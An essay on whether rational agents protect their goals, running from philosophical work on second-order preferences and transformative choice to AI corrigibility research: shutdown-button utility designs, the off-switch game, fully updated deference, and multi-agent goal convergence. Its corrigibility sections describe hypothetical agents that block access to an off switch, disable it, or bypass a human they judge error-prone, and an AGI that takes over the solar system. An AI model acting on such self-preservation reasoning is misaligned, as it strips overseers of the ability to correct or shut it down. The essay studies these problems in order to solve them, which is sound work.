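Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" has a similar attitude to morality. He is committed to living in the way that does the most good, but he doesn't make every decision by calculating which option would do the most good. When his wife seems unhappy, he spends money on an extra trip to see her because he loves her, although the money could have helped a charity dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton argues that he may do more good overall as the sort of person who makes such trips. He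 remains a consequentialist because he would change his way of life if he found that another would do more good.

Kate's late nights therefore don't show whether she has a new final goal, since the husband's trip is also not the best action by his own standard. A better test is whether she would take a pill that made her care less about writing if it began to make her miserable overall. If she would, happiness is still her final goal, and her love of good books is a disposition she keeps because it makes her happy. Refusing the pill because her books would get worse would mean that her final goal has changed and that she now protects the new one.

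Some benefits may be available only to people whose final goal actually changes. In 1995, Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley objected to Railton that someone who would end a friendship if it stopped doing the most good isn't a true friend. If they are right, an agent can't get the benefits of true friendship while remaining ready to end the friendship if it stops serving the agent's old goal.

Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't follow a Kantian morality, which doesn't judge acts by their consequences. He concludes that consequentialists would have reason to convert, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. They would be in much the same position as the agent facing the villain with the scanner.

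An artificial agent might rarely need to change its utility function, U, for this reason. It could store U separately from the quick rules of thumb it uses most of the time, and check occasionally that those rules still served U. There is no obvious reason why having U in memory would distract the agent, unless its designers had copied human psychology.

### Why people stick to their goals

Giving up a goal also has drawbacks, which are often reasons to keep it. Holton and colleagues review research on why people persist with their chosen goals even when a better option appears. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can spend the day planning that meal and ignore every other recipe. Changing to a curry would mean planning different steps, and psychologists have found that such switches take mental effort.

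Reconsidering a goal is worthwhile only if the expected improvement is greater than the effort. If reconsidering dinner takes 1 unit of effort and has a 5% chance of turning up a meal that is better by 10 units, the expected gain is only 0.5, so the cook should stick with lasagne. The paperclip maker uses similar reasoning but changes its goal instead of keeping it, deleting the alloy clause because guarding against an unlikely event isn't worth the resources it takes.

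Persistence can also protect a decision from the reversals that hyperbolic discounting causes. For example, a person who has decided to have lasagne for dinner may not even notice the takeaway on the way home.

Prior investment is only one reason people persist with a goal. In one experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, people chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Adults and children who learned this afterward tended to stick with their choice, although they hadn't yet put anything into it.

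Most of these goals are subgoals, though, which Bostrom's argument allows an agent to change. The research suggests that agents with limited time and attention do better if they are somewhat reluctant to change subgoals too. An observer therefore can't conclude that a goal is final just because an agent resists changing it. If the shop has no lasagne sheets, the cook may drive to another shop instead of changing the recipe, even though lasagne is only a means to having dinner.

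Some chosen goals acquire a value of their own. Holton and colleagues propose that progress towards a goal feels rewarding in itself, which helps people pursue values that are too distant or abstract to guide each step. But people may keep pursuing the goal after it has stopped serving those values. A meta-analysis cited in the review found that people who can let go of goals generally have better wellbeing, although among people at risk of depression the same ability was associated with more depressive symptoms.

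To meet Railton's condition, a person has to notice when a goal has stopped serving its purpose. In another experiment in the review, people working towards a goal paid less and less attention to the value of the alternatives, but still responded when their own goal lost value. A footballer who behaved like this would quit if football stopped being fun, but he might never discover that he would enjoy swimming more.

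## Preferences about one's own preferences

Kate's love of good books was worth having because it made her happy. But an agent might value having a particular desire even if the desire brought about nothing else. Its utility function U then assigns value to having certain goals, and the agent may be able to gain that value only by changing its current goals. Omohundro and Bostrom each describe a case of this kind.

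### Wanting to want

A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain and wants that desire to win, but he always loses his struggle against the craving. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him, though he may reason carefully about how to get the drug.

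All three take the drug, so an observer might not be able to tell them apart. But if someone offered them a pill that removed the craving, the unwilling addict would swallow it, the willing addict would refuse it, and the wanton would follow whichever desire was stronger at the time.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and before inducing the craving he might make sure that he can't get any. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, by contrast, wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this kind of want a second-order volition, and he thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

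The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey treated these attitudes formally in *Preference Among Preferences* (1974). In his theory an agent ranks propositions, which describe ways the world might be. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so it can have a place in the same ranking as "I smoke". If S > A means that someone prefers smoking to abstaining, a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke has the preference

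(A > S) > (S > A)

Suppose she gives 3 points to smoking and 5 points to being free of the wish to smoke.

| | Has the wish to smoke | Is free of the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 3 | 8 |
| Abstains | 0 | 5 |

She would like the 8 points best, but she can't get them because she won't smoke once she has lost the wish to. She can only choose between 3 and 5, so by the current-goal test she should get rid of the wish.

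Critics of Jeffrey's approach argue that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences it already has. This conclusion is close to Bostrom's, and it is correct for a smoker who gives no points to being free of the wish to smoke, since she would compare 3 with 0 and keep the wish. If the critics are right about everyone, the smoker in the table can't be even minimally rational. But her numbers are consistent, which is a reason to doubt that the critics' assumptions hold for all agents.

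The economist Amartya Sen arrived at second-order preferences in *Rational Fools* (1977) by criticizing economists' use of a single ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare and choices. He thought that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". John Harsanyi had given each person two rankings, one personal and one ethical, but *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that this leaves open what to do when they conflict. Sen proposed a ranking of rankings, which can also compare imperfect alternatives. Someone who admires complete impartiality but can't achieve it may still think it better to care about family and friends than only about himself.

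### For its own sake or for its effects

Frankfurt does not restrict the reasons for a second-order preference, so the paperclip maker has one too. It prefers keeping U to valuing staples, but only because keeping U leads to more paperclips.

To separate the two kinds of reason, let *g* be the agent's goals and *o* everything else that happens. The paperclip maker's utility is U(*o*), and *g* matters to it only because *g* affects *o*. The smoker's utility is U(*o*, *g*), which can differ between two situations that are identical except for what she wants.

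One test is whether the agent would still want the goal if it could get the same effects another way. The defender in the deterrence game would no longer want revenge if a wall kept attackers out just as well. Frankfurt's physician might not want the craving if a book taught him as much about his patients. An agent that wants compassion for its own sake would still want it if someone else were helping everyone who needed help.

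Bruckner (2011), in *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality*, argues that second-order preferences matter only when evaluating actions that change or maintain first-order preferences, not actions aimed at ordinary ends. Even then, they don't automatically override the agent's other preferences. Bruckner would put them in the same ordering as everything else the agent wants. The notation U(*o*, *g*) includes them in that ordering, so the current-goal test needs no special rule for them.

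### The agent that wants its utility function to be zero

In Omohundro's example, an agent's utility function, U, is the total future time during which the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. Suppose the agent will run for 100 days and it is now day 1. If it keeps U, the stored function has the value 0 on day 100, because no future remains. The value is 1 on every earlier day, because day 100 is the only future day on which it is zero. Keeping U therefore scores 1, while overwriting it tonight with a function that gives every outcome zero scores 99.

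If the machine ran forever, it would be impossible to say what keeping U was worth. The value on any day would be zero if and only if it was nonzero on every later day, and no infinite series of values can follow that rule. The philosopher Stephen Yablo found the same paradox in an infinite list of sentences that all read "Every later sentence in this list is false." Omohundro calls this function "obscure", which seems fair.

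After the change, the agent is indifferent to everything, so it has no wish to restore U or to stop anyone from giving it another goal. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that an engineer installs a permanent goal of making staples. The agent can then expect only about 19 days at zero, as measured by U, instead of 99. It should therefore lock the memory or build a guard before overwriting U.

Alternatively, the agent could choose a new function that gives 0 as long as nobody has altered that function, and −1 otherwise. This function also has the value zero every day, and an agent with it would defend it. So even here, an agent with U has reason to choose a replacement that it would then protect.

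### The agent that wants to be compassionate

Bostrom's agent has a final goal of becoming the type of agent that certain values, such as compassion, motivate. Suppose U counts paperclips and adds a bonus of *b* points if the agent is compassionate. At present it makes 1,000 paperclips a year. A compassionate version would spend half its wire money on people in need and make 500. The change passes the current-goal test if

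500 + *b* > 1,000

so *b* must be more than 500. Wanting to be compassionate isn't enough to make the agent change if it wants paperclips much more.

The agent's preferences after the change depend on how much of U it keeps. Suppose it replaces U entirely with a concern for other people's suffering. It will now resist becoming cruel or indifferent, because it would then do less to relieve that suffering. But it won't necessarily protect its compassion. Suppose it runs a hospital that treats 20 patients a day, and replacing its compassion with a cold desire to maximize the number of patients treated would raise that to 30. If it cares only about the patients, it should accept the change. Under U it would have refused, because U rewarded being motivated by compassion rather than treating patients.

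To make the compassion last, the agent could keep the clause about its own motives alongside its new concern for others. It would then weigh treating ten more patients a day against the bonus for remaining compassionate, and would refuse to give up its compassion if the bonus were large enough. This makes the change more stable, but an agent that leaves ten people untreated in order to stay compassionate is not very compassionate.

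### An exception, or obedience?

One could argue that these cases aren't exceptions to goal protection, because each agent is following its present goal, which includes having that goal replaced.

This is true of the agents' reasons, but the argument for goal protection still fails for them. That argument relies on the claim that an agent will do more to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. This is false for Omohundro's agent, because having U keeps the stored value from being zero. The defender that adopts a revenge term, by contrast, would still do more for U after an attack if it kept U. It changes only because of how attackers respond. Omohundro's and Bostrom's agents would have reason to change even if nobody else knew or cared what their goals were.

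Explaining every change as obedience also risks the same circularity as the reply about wireheading. To avoid it, we need evidence from before the change that the agent valued having the new goal, such as a willingness to give something up for it.

Second-order preferences can also make an agent protect its goals more strongly. The willing addict values his craving as well as the drug, so he has another reason to refuse the pill. Parfit's young Russian considered his ideals essential to who he was. If the paperclip maker gave itself 500 points for *being* a paperclip maker, the villain with the scanner would have to threaten a larger loss to get it to agree to change. An observer who knows only that an agent has preferences about its preferences can't tell whether they make its goals more or less stable.

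A person's preferences about their own preferences can conflict. Bostrom notes that people's goals can be inconsistent and that some people may want to change a few of them for that reason. Frankfurt says that someone can have preferences of a third or higher order, though he thinks a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire.

### When the agent can't foresee what it will value

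Bostrom's example of deciding to have a child assumes that people have some idea of what they are choosing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what being a parent will be like until they are one, just as they can't know what durian fruit tastes like until they try it. Parenthood may also change what a person cares about most.

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, explain why this is a problem for decision theory. To calculate the expected utility of having a child, a person might consider whether the relationship will last and whether money will be tight, give each combination a utility, multiply it by the combination's probability, and add the results. Paul thinks this calculation fails because the utilities depend on an experience the person can't imagine.

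Paul proposes that the person ask how much they want to discover what being a parent is like and who they will become, instead of how good life as a parent will be. She calls the value of this discovery revelatory value. Her proposal amends the current-goal test without abandoning it, since the person still chooses by a present preference. Strohmaier and Messerli think the proposal conflicts with Paul's claim that an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome from the inside, which someone who chooses by revelatory value doesn't do.

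Other philosophers think the original calculation can still work. Reuter and Messerli point out that the experience may not matter enough to change the decision. In their example, the partner's wishes have a weight of 0.40, money 0.35 and the experience 0.25. The partner wants a child, so having one scores 1 on the partner's wishes and not having one scores 0. Money scores 0.5 either way.

| Option | Score without the experience | Score if the experience fully favours not having a child |
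|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Don't have a child | 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 | 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425 |

Having a child is the better choice even in the worst case. But this reasoning would fail if parenthood also changed how much weight people give to different considerations. Reuter and Messerli surveyed people with and without children and found similar weights in both groups. Critics reply that people may give the experience little weight because it is hard to evaluate, not because it is unimportant to them.

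Richard Pettigrew suggests using other people's testimony. If 40% of comparable parents put the utility of having a child at 2 and 60% put it at 4, a person can use the weighted average, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Yoaav Isaacs objects that this requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which ordinary decision theory doesn't provide. There is some evidence that people are no worse at predicting how happy a transformative experience will make them than at predicting the effects of other experiences.

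Even perfect testimony wouldn't settle the matter under the current-goal test. The 2 and the 4 are the values people place on parenthood after it has changed them. They count for the person deciding only if that person's current goal gives weight to how satisfied they will be later.

### Which self should choose

Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Anne, who wants to keep travelling the world with her partner. She expects that if she had a baby, she would come to prefer having the baby and a settled life. The preferences she foresees conflict with the ones she has now.

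Isaacs thinks the answer is easy. Anne should maximize expected utility by her current beliefs and utilities, which is the current-goal test. Strohmaier and Messerli find this too simple, because it can lead people to work against their later selves. They imagine Luke, who values his working life and resents his later self for wanting to retire and go fishing. By his present preferences, Luke might do well to save less money so that his later self can't afford to retire. Defenders of the test can reply that most people, unlike Luke, care about what they will want in the future, and that this concern is already part of U.

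Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposes that Anne should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. This agrees with the current-goal test if that second-order preference is already part of U with a definite weight, but not if it always overrides her other preferences, which Bruckner denies it should. Strohmaier and Messerli also object that it isn't obvious why a preference should have more authority because it is about other preferences, and that Anne's second-order preferences might change along with the rest when she becomes a mother.

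In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew rejects the current-goal test more directly. He argues that Anne should use a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and possible future selves. Suppose the scores are as follows, leaving out her past selves.

| Option | Score by present Anne | Score by later Anne | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep travelling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
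| Have a child | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

If *w* is the weight given to Anne's present self, having a child scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*, so she should have a child if *w* is less than 0.6. Setting *w* = 1 gives the current-goal test. With *w* = 0, Anne resembles the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which scores each moment by the values the agent will have then.

The average has some of the same weakness as that agent. Suppose a pill would make Anne assign a value of 100 to whatever happened to her, while her present self assigns 0 to taking it. With equal weights the pill scores 50, far more than travelling or having a child. To reject it, she would have to give the self who had taken the pill a weight below 6%. Pettigrew's view of personal identity is similar to Parfit's, so one could justify a low weight by arguing that this self has little connection with present Anne. The method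 also depends on putting different selves' utilities on one scale. Pettigrew thinks this is easier than comparing different people's utilities, because a person's later self knows a good deal about her earlier selves' minds.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people usually come to value something through a long effort to learn its value, and that it is a mistake to look for a single moment of choice. A student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music may enrol in a music class because she suspects she is missing something. She may need to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she is also listening for the sake of a value she expects to understand properly only later. Callard calls this second kind of reason "proleptic".

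Callard rejects the current-goal test for such people because an aspirant treats her present values as a poor standard. The student would think she had failed if she finished the class liking only what she liked before. This raises the dilemma Petersen took from Hume, in which the student's new value seems either to follow from her old ones or to be arbitrary. Callard answers that the later self's values explain the effort, because the student is trying to live up to them.

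An advocate of the test could reply that the student already has a vague goal of enjoying what is worth enjoying, and is only learning what this goal requires. That may be true of some students. Callard's account is more plausible when a person's present goals are too vague to score the alternatives. It gives no reason to expect aspiration from an agent, such as the paperclip maker, that has a precise U and finds nothing lacking in it.

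### Building an agent that wants correction

Omohundro doubted that anyone would want to build an agent whose utility function referred to itself. Researchers have since tried to design goals of roughly this kind because they want AI systems to accept correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible agent would also avoid deceiving its programmers and make sure any machines it built were corrigible.

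They concentrate on a small part of the problem, how to design an agent that switches itself off when someone presses a button. The obvious method is to give the agent one utility function to use until someone presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, to use afterwards. Suppose the agent expects to earn 100 points from making paperclips if nobody presses the button. Its behavior then depends on how many points it would get for shutting down.

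| Points for shutting down after a press | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stops people from reaching the button |
| 1,000 | Presses the button itself or provokes someone into pressing it |
| Exactly what it would have earned otherwise | Doesn't care whether anyone presses it |

The last row is Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, and the simulated car factory described earlier used a version of it. Soares and colleagues object that indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. If it could turn the button's wire into one more paperclip, it would do so, because it would score 101 points instead of 100. It would also have no reason to put a working button on the machines it built. They conclude that none of the proposals they examined meets all their requirements.

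A general preference for correction is even harder to specify. Suppose U gives points for having whatever goal the programmers have approved. The agent could earn those points by persuading the programmers to approve the goal it already has. The programmers would have to reward approval only if the agent hadn't manipulated anyone, and they would need a definition of manipulation that still allowed the agent to explain itself.

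As with compassion, stability is a problem here. If the programmers install a new goal that leaves out the preference for correction, an agent following U will accept it and then resist any further change. The programmers could prevent this by writing U so that the agent values *remaining* correctable, but the agent would then have a reason to resist one correction, the removal of that clause.

### The off-switch game

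Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what it ought to want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues describe a robot whose final goal is to do what a human wants, although it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Let V be the action's value to the human. If the human knows V and chooses rationally, waiting is worth E[max(V, 0)], and this is never less than the better of the other two options:

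E[max(V, 0)] ≥ max(E[V], 0)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even if it doesn't value being switched off for its own sake.

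The robot, like the agent that collected rocks or diamonds, is only learning what its goal requires, so this isn't an exception to goal protection. It accepts correction because correction is informative, so whether it cooperates depends on how much it has left to learn and how reliable the human is. Suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e*.

| Chance that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait | Waits if |
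|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | *e* is below 40% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | *e* is below 1% |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right will bypass a human who makes a mistake more than one time in a hundred. Once the robot has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it no longer has a reason to let them switch it off. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It would be harmless if the robot's conclusions were correct. But Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error in such a system's prior beliefs or its model of the human can remove its incentive to obey just when people most need to switch it off.

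In the original game, the human also knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption. They find that even a robot that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to avoid being switched off, because it has information the human lacks. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the robot defer less often.

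Some recent proposals therefore return to giving the agent preferences that don't depend on doubt. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi replaces a single utility function with five, ranked in strict order of priority: deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, avoiding large side effects, and the agent's task. He proves that an agent built this way is corrigible in the game that Garber and colleagues studied. The ordering prevents the agent from sacrificing access to its off switch to do better at its task, though designers still have to give it an accurate measure of deference. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an adversary will ever violate corrigibility.

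In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. He proves that, under further conditions, such an agent will ignore the probability of an early shutdown when choosing what to do. It doesn't need to value the shutdown button being pressed, so it has no reason to press the button itself. But it could still object to a change of goal that left its running time the same, so its programmers might have to switch it off before changing its goal.

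Anthropic considers both approaches in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Anthropic wants this priority not to depend on Claude's other values or doubts about its own judgment, though it also explains its reasons and hopes Claude will agree with them. Writing down such a preference doesn't ensure that training will produce it. But a model that had it would leave the off switch alone even if it were 99% sure its action was right and knew that the human was wrong one time in ten.

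## What the exceptions do to instrumental convergence

If goal-content integrity holds, an observer can predict something about a capable agent without knowing what it ultimately wants. But "agents protect their goals" can mean at least three things, and the exceptions don't affect them equally:

- Resistance: an agent resists changes that are bad by its present goals.
- Persistence: an agent keeps the same goals over time.
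- Predictability: an observer who knows an agent's present goals can work out its future ones.

An agent that applies the current-goal test will resist changes that are bad by its present goals. Its goals will persist only if the changes open to it are bad in this way. Goals that persist are predictable, because the agent will want tomorrow what it wants today. Goals that change can also be predictable, since an observer may be able to foresee the change.

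| Kind of exception | Does resistance hold? | Does the goal persist? | Can an observer predict the new goal from the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge terms and promises | Yes | Mostly, with a term added | Roughly, if the observer knows whom the agent deals with |
| Threats, payments and mergers | Yes | In part or not at all | Only by also knowing what the other side wants |
| Storage costs | Yes | All but the deleted part | Yes, given the costs and probabilities |
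| Preferences about preferences | Yes | No | Often, since the old goal describes the new one |
| Time inconsistency | At each moment, but by a shifting standard | Not until the agent fixes its weights | Yes, given the date of the rewrite |

The exceptions are consistent with the prediction that an agent will resist goal changes that are bad by its present utility function, U, because in every case the agent accepts a change that is good by U. The prediction faces separate challenges. Imperfect agents may accept harmful changes by mistake, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires goal preservation at all.

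Threats make an agent's future goals the hardest to predict. Someone who knows that an agent wants paperclips can't tell whether a villain with a scanner will demand that it switch to staples or thumbtacks. After several changes, the agent may even have the opposite goal, like the paperclip maker that joined an alliance and ended up eliminating paperclips.

The other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list depend only partly on the agent keeping its final goal. Suppose the paperclip maker can give up 10 paperclips now to get a factory that will make 100 next year. If it expects to keep its goal, the factory is worth a net 90 paperclips. If it expects to give half its output to another goal by then, the factory is worth a net 40, and if it expects to want only staples, the factory is a net loss of 10. So an agent that foresees a change of goal has less reason to gather resources for its later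 self. But once it wants staples, it has a new reason to want a factory. An observer who can't predict the agent's final goal may still be able to predict that it will want wire, which is useful for making both paperclips and staples.

### Strong and weak orthogonality

Miller and colleagues present their examples mainly as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, of which they distinguish a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak version holds that for more or less any such pair there is *some* environment in which the two are compatible.

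The exceptions are a reason to reject the strong version, because an agent's intelligence affects which changes it makes to its goals. For example, suppose two paperclip-making programs operate in a town where suppliers can read a program's goals. The more intelligent program works out that an aversion to cheating would win it better contracts, and gives itself one. The other doesn't work this out. Someone who knows how intelligent each program is can then infer something about its goals.

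Miller and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could instead count as exceptions to goal-content integrity, which seems a more natural description. A brilliant agent that cares only about paperclips could exist in this town, but it would have a reason to change its goal. The strong thesis therefore fails as a claim about which goals will last, not about which goals are possible. Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence might want only paperclips needs only the weak thesis, because the warning holds if such an agent could keep its goal in some environment we might create.

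### One agent, a few rivals, or many

Miller and colleagues analyze three environments and conclude that how much an agent changes its goals depends on how much it has to care about others.

An agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment doesn't need anyone's trust, so it will probably keep its goals, but even this agent might expect to meet equals one day. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI that took over the solar system might consider what other civilizations would later infer about its values from how it treated life on Earth. Suppose sparing humanity would mean making 1 million fewer paperclips, but would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning an alliance worth 5 billion paperclips. The expected gain is 5 million, so the AGI should spare us. But it could do so without changing U, and it wouldn't spare us if the chance were one in ten thousand.

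When a few other agents are strong enough to matter, the agent will probably change its goals in some of the ways described in the sections on commitment, threats and agreements. How much of U it gives up depends on its bargaining position.

The third environment contains many comparable agents, and falling slightly behind the others is fatal. Miller and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, an agent there will abandon almost all of its original goal and adopt one that helps it survive, largely by influencing how others treat it. In their example, agents meet in random pairs every day. Each pair plays a game in which both do better if they cooperate, but they can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing each other goals that favour it.

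Suppose an agent devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing others. Miller and colleagues assume only that an agent with a higher p wins more resources. For example, say the agent wins 100p units of metal a day and uses a fraction 1 − p of the metal to make paperclips.

| p | Metal won | Metal used for paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 |

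The agent would choose p = 0.5 if it could ignore its neighbours. But suppose it will die if it wins less metal than they do. When a neighbour moves to 0.51, the agent has to follow, because 0.51 still leaves 24.99 units for paperclips, while dying would leave none. The neighbour then moves to 0.52. Every step passes the current-goal test, yet p ends up close to 1. Miller and colleagues compare this to perfect competition in economics, where firms compete away all their profits.

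Resistance therefore holds in this environment, but persistence almost completely fails. Predictability fails in an unusual way, since an observer can predict the agent's future goal from the environment without knowing its present one. If one utility function is better for survival than all others, agents that began by valuing paperclips, poetry or prime numbers will end up with nearly the same goal. Miller and colleagues cite a similar prediction that when people can choose their own DNA, those who care about anything except reproduction will eventually lose out to those who don't, if competition is fierce enough.

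### Would agents really end up with the same goals?

Miller and colleagues stress that convergence on a single goal is only a possibility. Their argument for intense competition depends on four conditions: many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, all have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to reduce competition.

The condition about technology is the easiest to defend over long periods, because all the agents may eventually reach the limit of what anyone can discover, if there is one. Until then, an agent with a better way of making energy can spend some of it on paperclips without falling behind. The condition that a slight disadvantage is fatal is more doubtful. Distance, good defences or a large reserve of metal could let an agent survive with a lower p than its neighbours.

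The condition about coordination is in tension with the rest of the argument. The agents change their goals because visible goals let them trust each other, and agents that trust each other could agree to stop the race. In the table, a binding agreement to keep p at 0.5 would give each of them 25 units for paperclips instead of 0.99. Miller and colleagues note that visible goals would make such an agreement more stable, because cheating would be easier to detect. But an agent might cheat in a way that only one neighbour could see, to win that neighbour's favour. They leave open whether the agents would escape the race.

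Convergence could also undermine itself. If all the agents come to value the same thing, such as the total number of paperclips, they can cooperate more easily and compete less. But if each comes to value its *own* survival, their goals conflict even though they are worded the same.

There may also be no single best goal. A utility function that suits the neighbourhood of a black hole might not suit the space between galaxies. Miller and colleagues reply that one master function could specify the best goal for every place, though an agent might store only the part it needs. They also describe a population in which agents can be aggressive or passive. Suppose two passive agents who meet get 5 each, an aggressive agent who meets a passive one gets 10 while the passive one gets 0, and two aggressive agents fight and lose 5 each. If a share x of the population is aggressive, an aggressive agent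 averages 10 − 15x and a passive one 5 − 5x. The averages are equal when x is one half, so the population settles into an even mixture of two goals.

The argument also assumes that competitors can see p. All agents in this environment have reason to *act* as if survival came first, whatever their final goals. They gain by changing the goals themselves only if others respond to those goals. If others can't see its goals, the paperclip maker can fight for metal as hard as anyone and still keep U.

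Miller and colleagues expect that the weight on paperclips would probably never reach zero, because the paperclip maker would have arranged to accept only changes that increased the expected number of paperclips. This fits the current-goal test. Cutting the weight from 1% to zero would keep the agent alive but produce no paperclips, so it would score no better than death under U. But if a slight disadvantage is fatal, a rival that gives paperclips no weight will eventually replace the agent. The environment in their fictional story isn't quite that harsh. The AGI ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of the weight in its goals, but it controls so much that the resources it uses on them could have supported trillions of people.

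### Why this doesn't make AI safer

Miller and colleagues write in their abstract that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI. The three environments help explain why. The dominant agent could do people the most harm and has the least reason to change its goals. Agents under intense competition would change their goals, but towards whatever helps them survive. Caring about people helps with that only if people, or agents that care about people, can affect whether they survive.

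The environment with a few rivals is more hopeful for humanity. In the story, humanity gets a share of the AGI's utility function because the AGI's programmers bargained with it while they could still switch it off. They also had to be able to tell whether the AGI had really changed its utility function.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a similar bargain among many superintelligent AIs. In their simple model, humanity survives a single such AI if and only if that AI shares human values. If many AIs bargain, those with human values get a share of resources proportional to their number. Suppose each AI has a 50% chance of sharing our values. A single AI then gives humanity an even chance of getting all the resources or none, while many AIs give it about half for certain, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk. The bargain resembles a merger of goals in which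 each goal is weighted roughly by its holders' bargaining power.

Cappelen and colleagues list several ways this could go wrong. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining. Hostile AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with friendly ones present. The friendly AIs might also be weaker, because their developers gave up some capability to make them safe. They conclude that it is hard to say whether one AI or many would be better for us.

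### Drawing an agent's desires at random

The exceptions show that goal protection sometimes fails, but not how often. To address this, Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He first separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that having certain things, such as resources, would help most agents, and that most agents will rationally *pursue* them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

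Thorstad (2026) draws the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

For goal protection, the gap between the two claims is usually small. Unlike the billionaire, who has to earn a fortune, an agent already has its goals, and in a quiet factory it keeps them by doing nothing. The gap grows when someone wants the goals changed, because keeping them may then mean losing a contract, fighting a war or being switched off. Most of the exceptions involving other agents arise in such cases.

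In Gallow's model, an agent called Sia assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. We expect the same number on average for every outcome, deviations above and below that average are equally likely, and we can't infer anything about one number from the others. Gallow calls an action convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked at random from her options. With four options, an action she has a 30% chance of choosing is convergent, because picking at random would give it a 25% chance.

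In a single decision between two actions, this method predicts nothing, because random desires are equally likely to favour either. But when Sia makes a series of decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping her desires. Gallow explains why with a simple case in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper. Sia decides whether to keep her desires, and then chooses between A and B. If she changes her desires, she will choose B.

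If she cares only about A and B, she never has a reason to change her desires, because she can get B either way and can get A only by keeping them. But Gallow also lets her care about whether her desires change, which makes three outcomes matter: keeping them and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting B. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever of the first two she likes better, so Gallow concludes that the chance of her keeping them is above 50%. If her values for the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one she values most, so the chance is two thirds. The remaining third are agents that happen to value having changed, which is the exception for preferences about one's own preferences.

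Extending the example shows how weak this kind of convergence can be. Suppose Sia could adopt any of three new sets of desires, each leading to its own outcome. There are now five outcomes, and she can reach two of them by keeping her desires, so the chance that she keeps them is 2/5. That is higher than the 1/5 chance of any particular change, and higher than the 1/4 chance each option would have if she picked at random. But the chance that she changes her desires in *some* way is 3/5.

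The bias also depends on her having a choice later. If someone will impose a single outcome on her unless she changes her desires, then keeping them and changing them each lead to one outcome, and the chance falls to one half. This is roughly the villain's threat, except that random desires are as likely to favour destruction as any other outcome.

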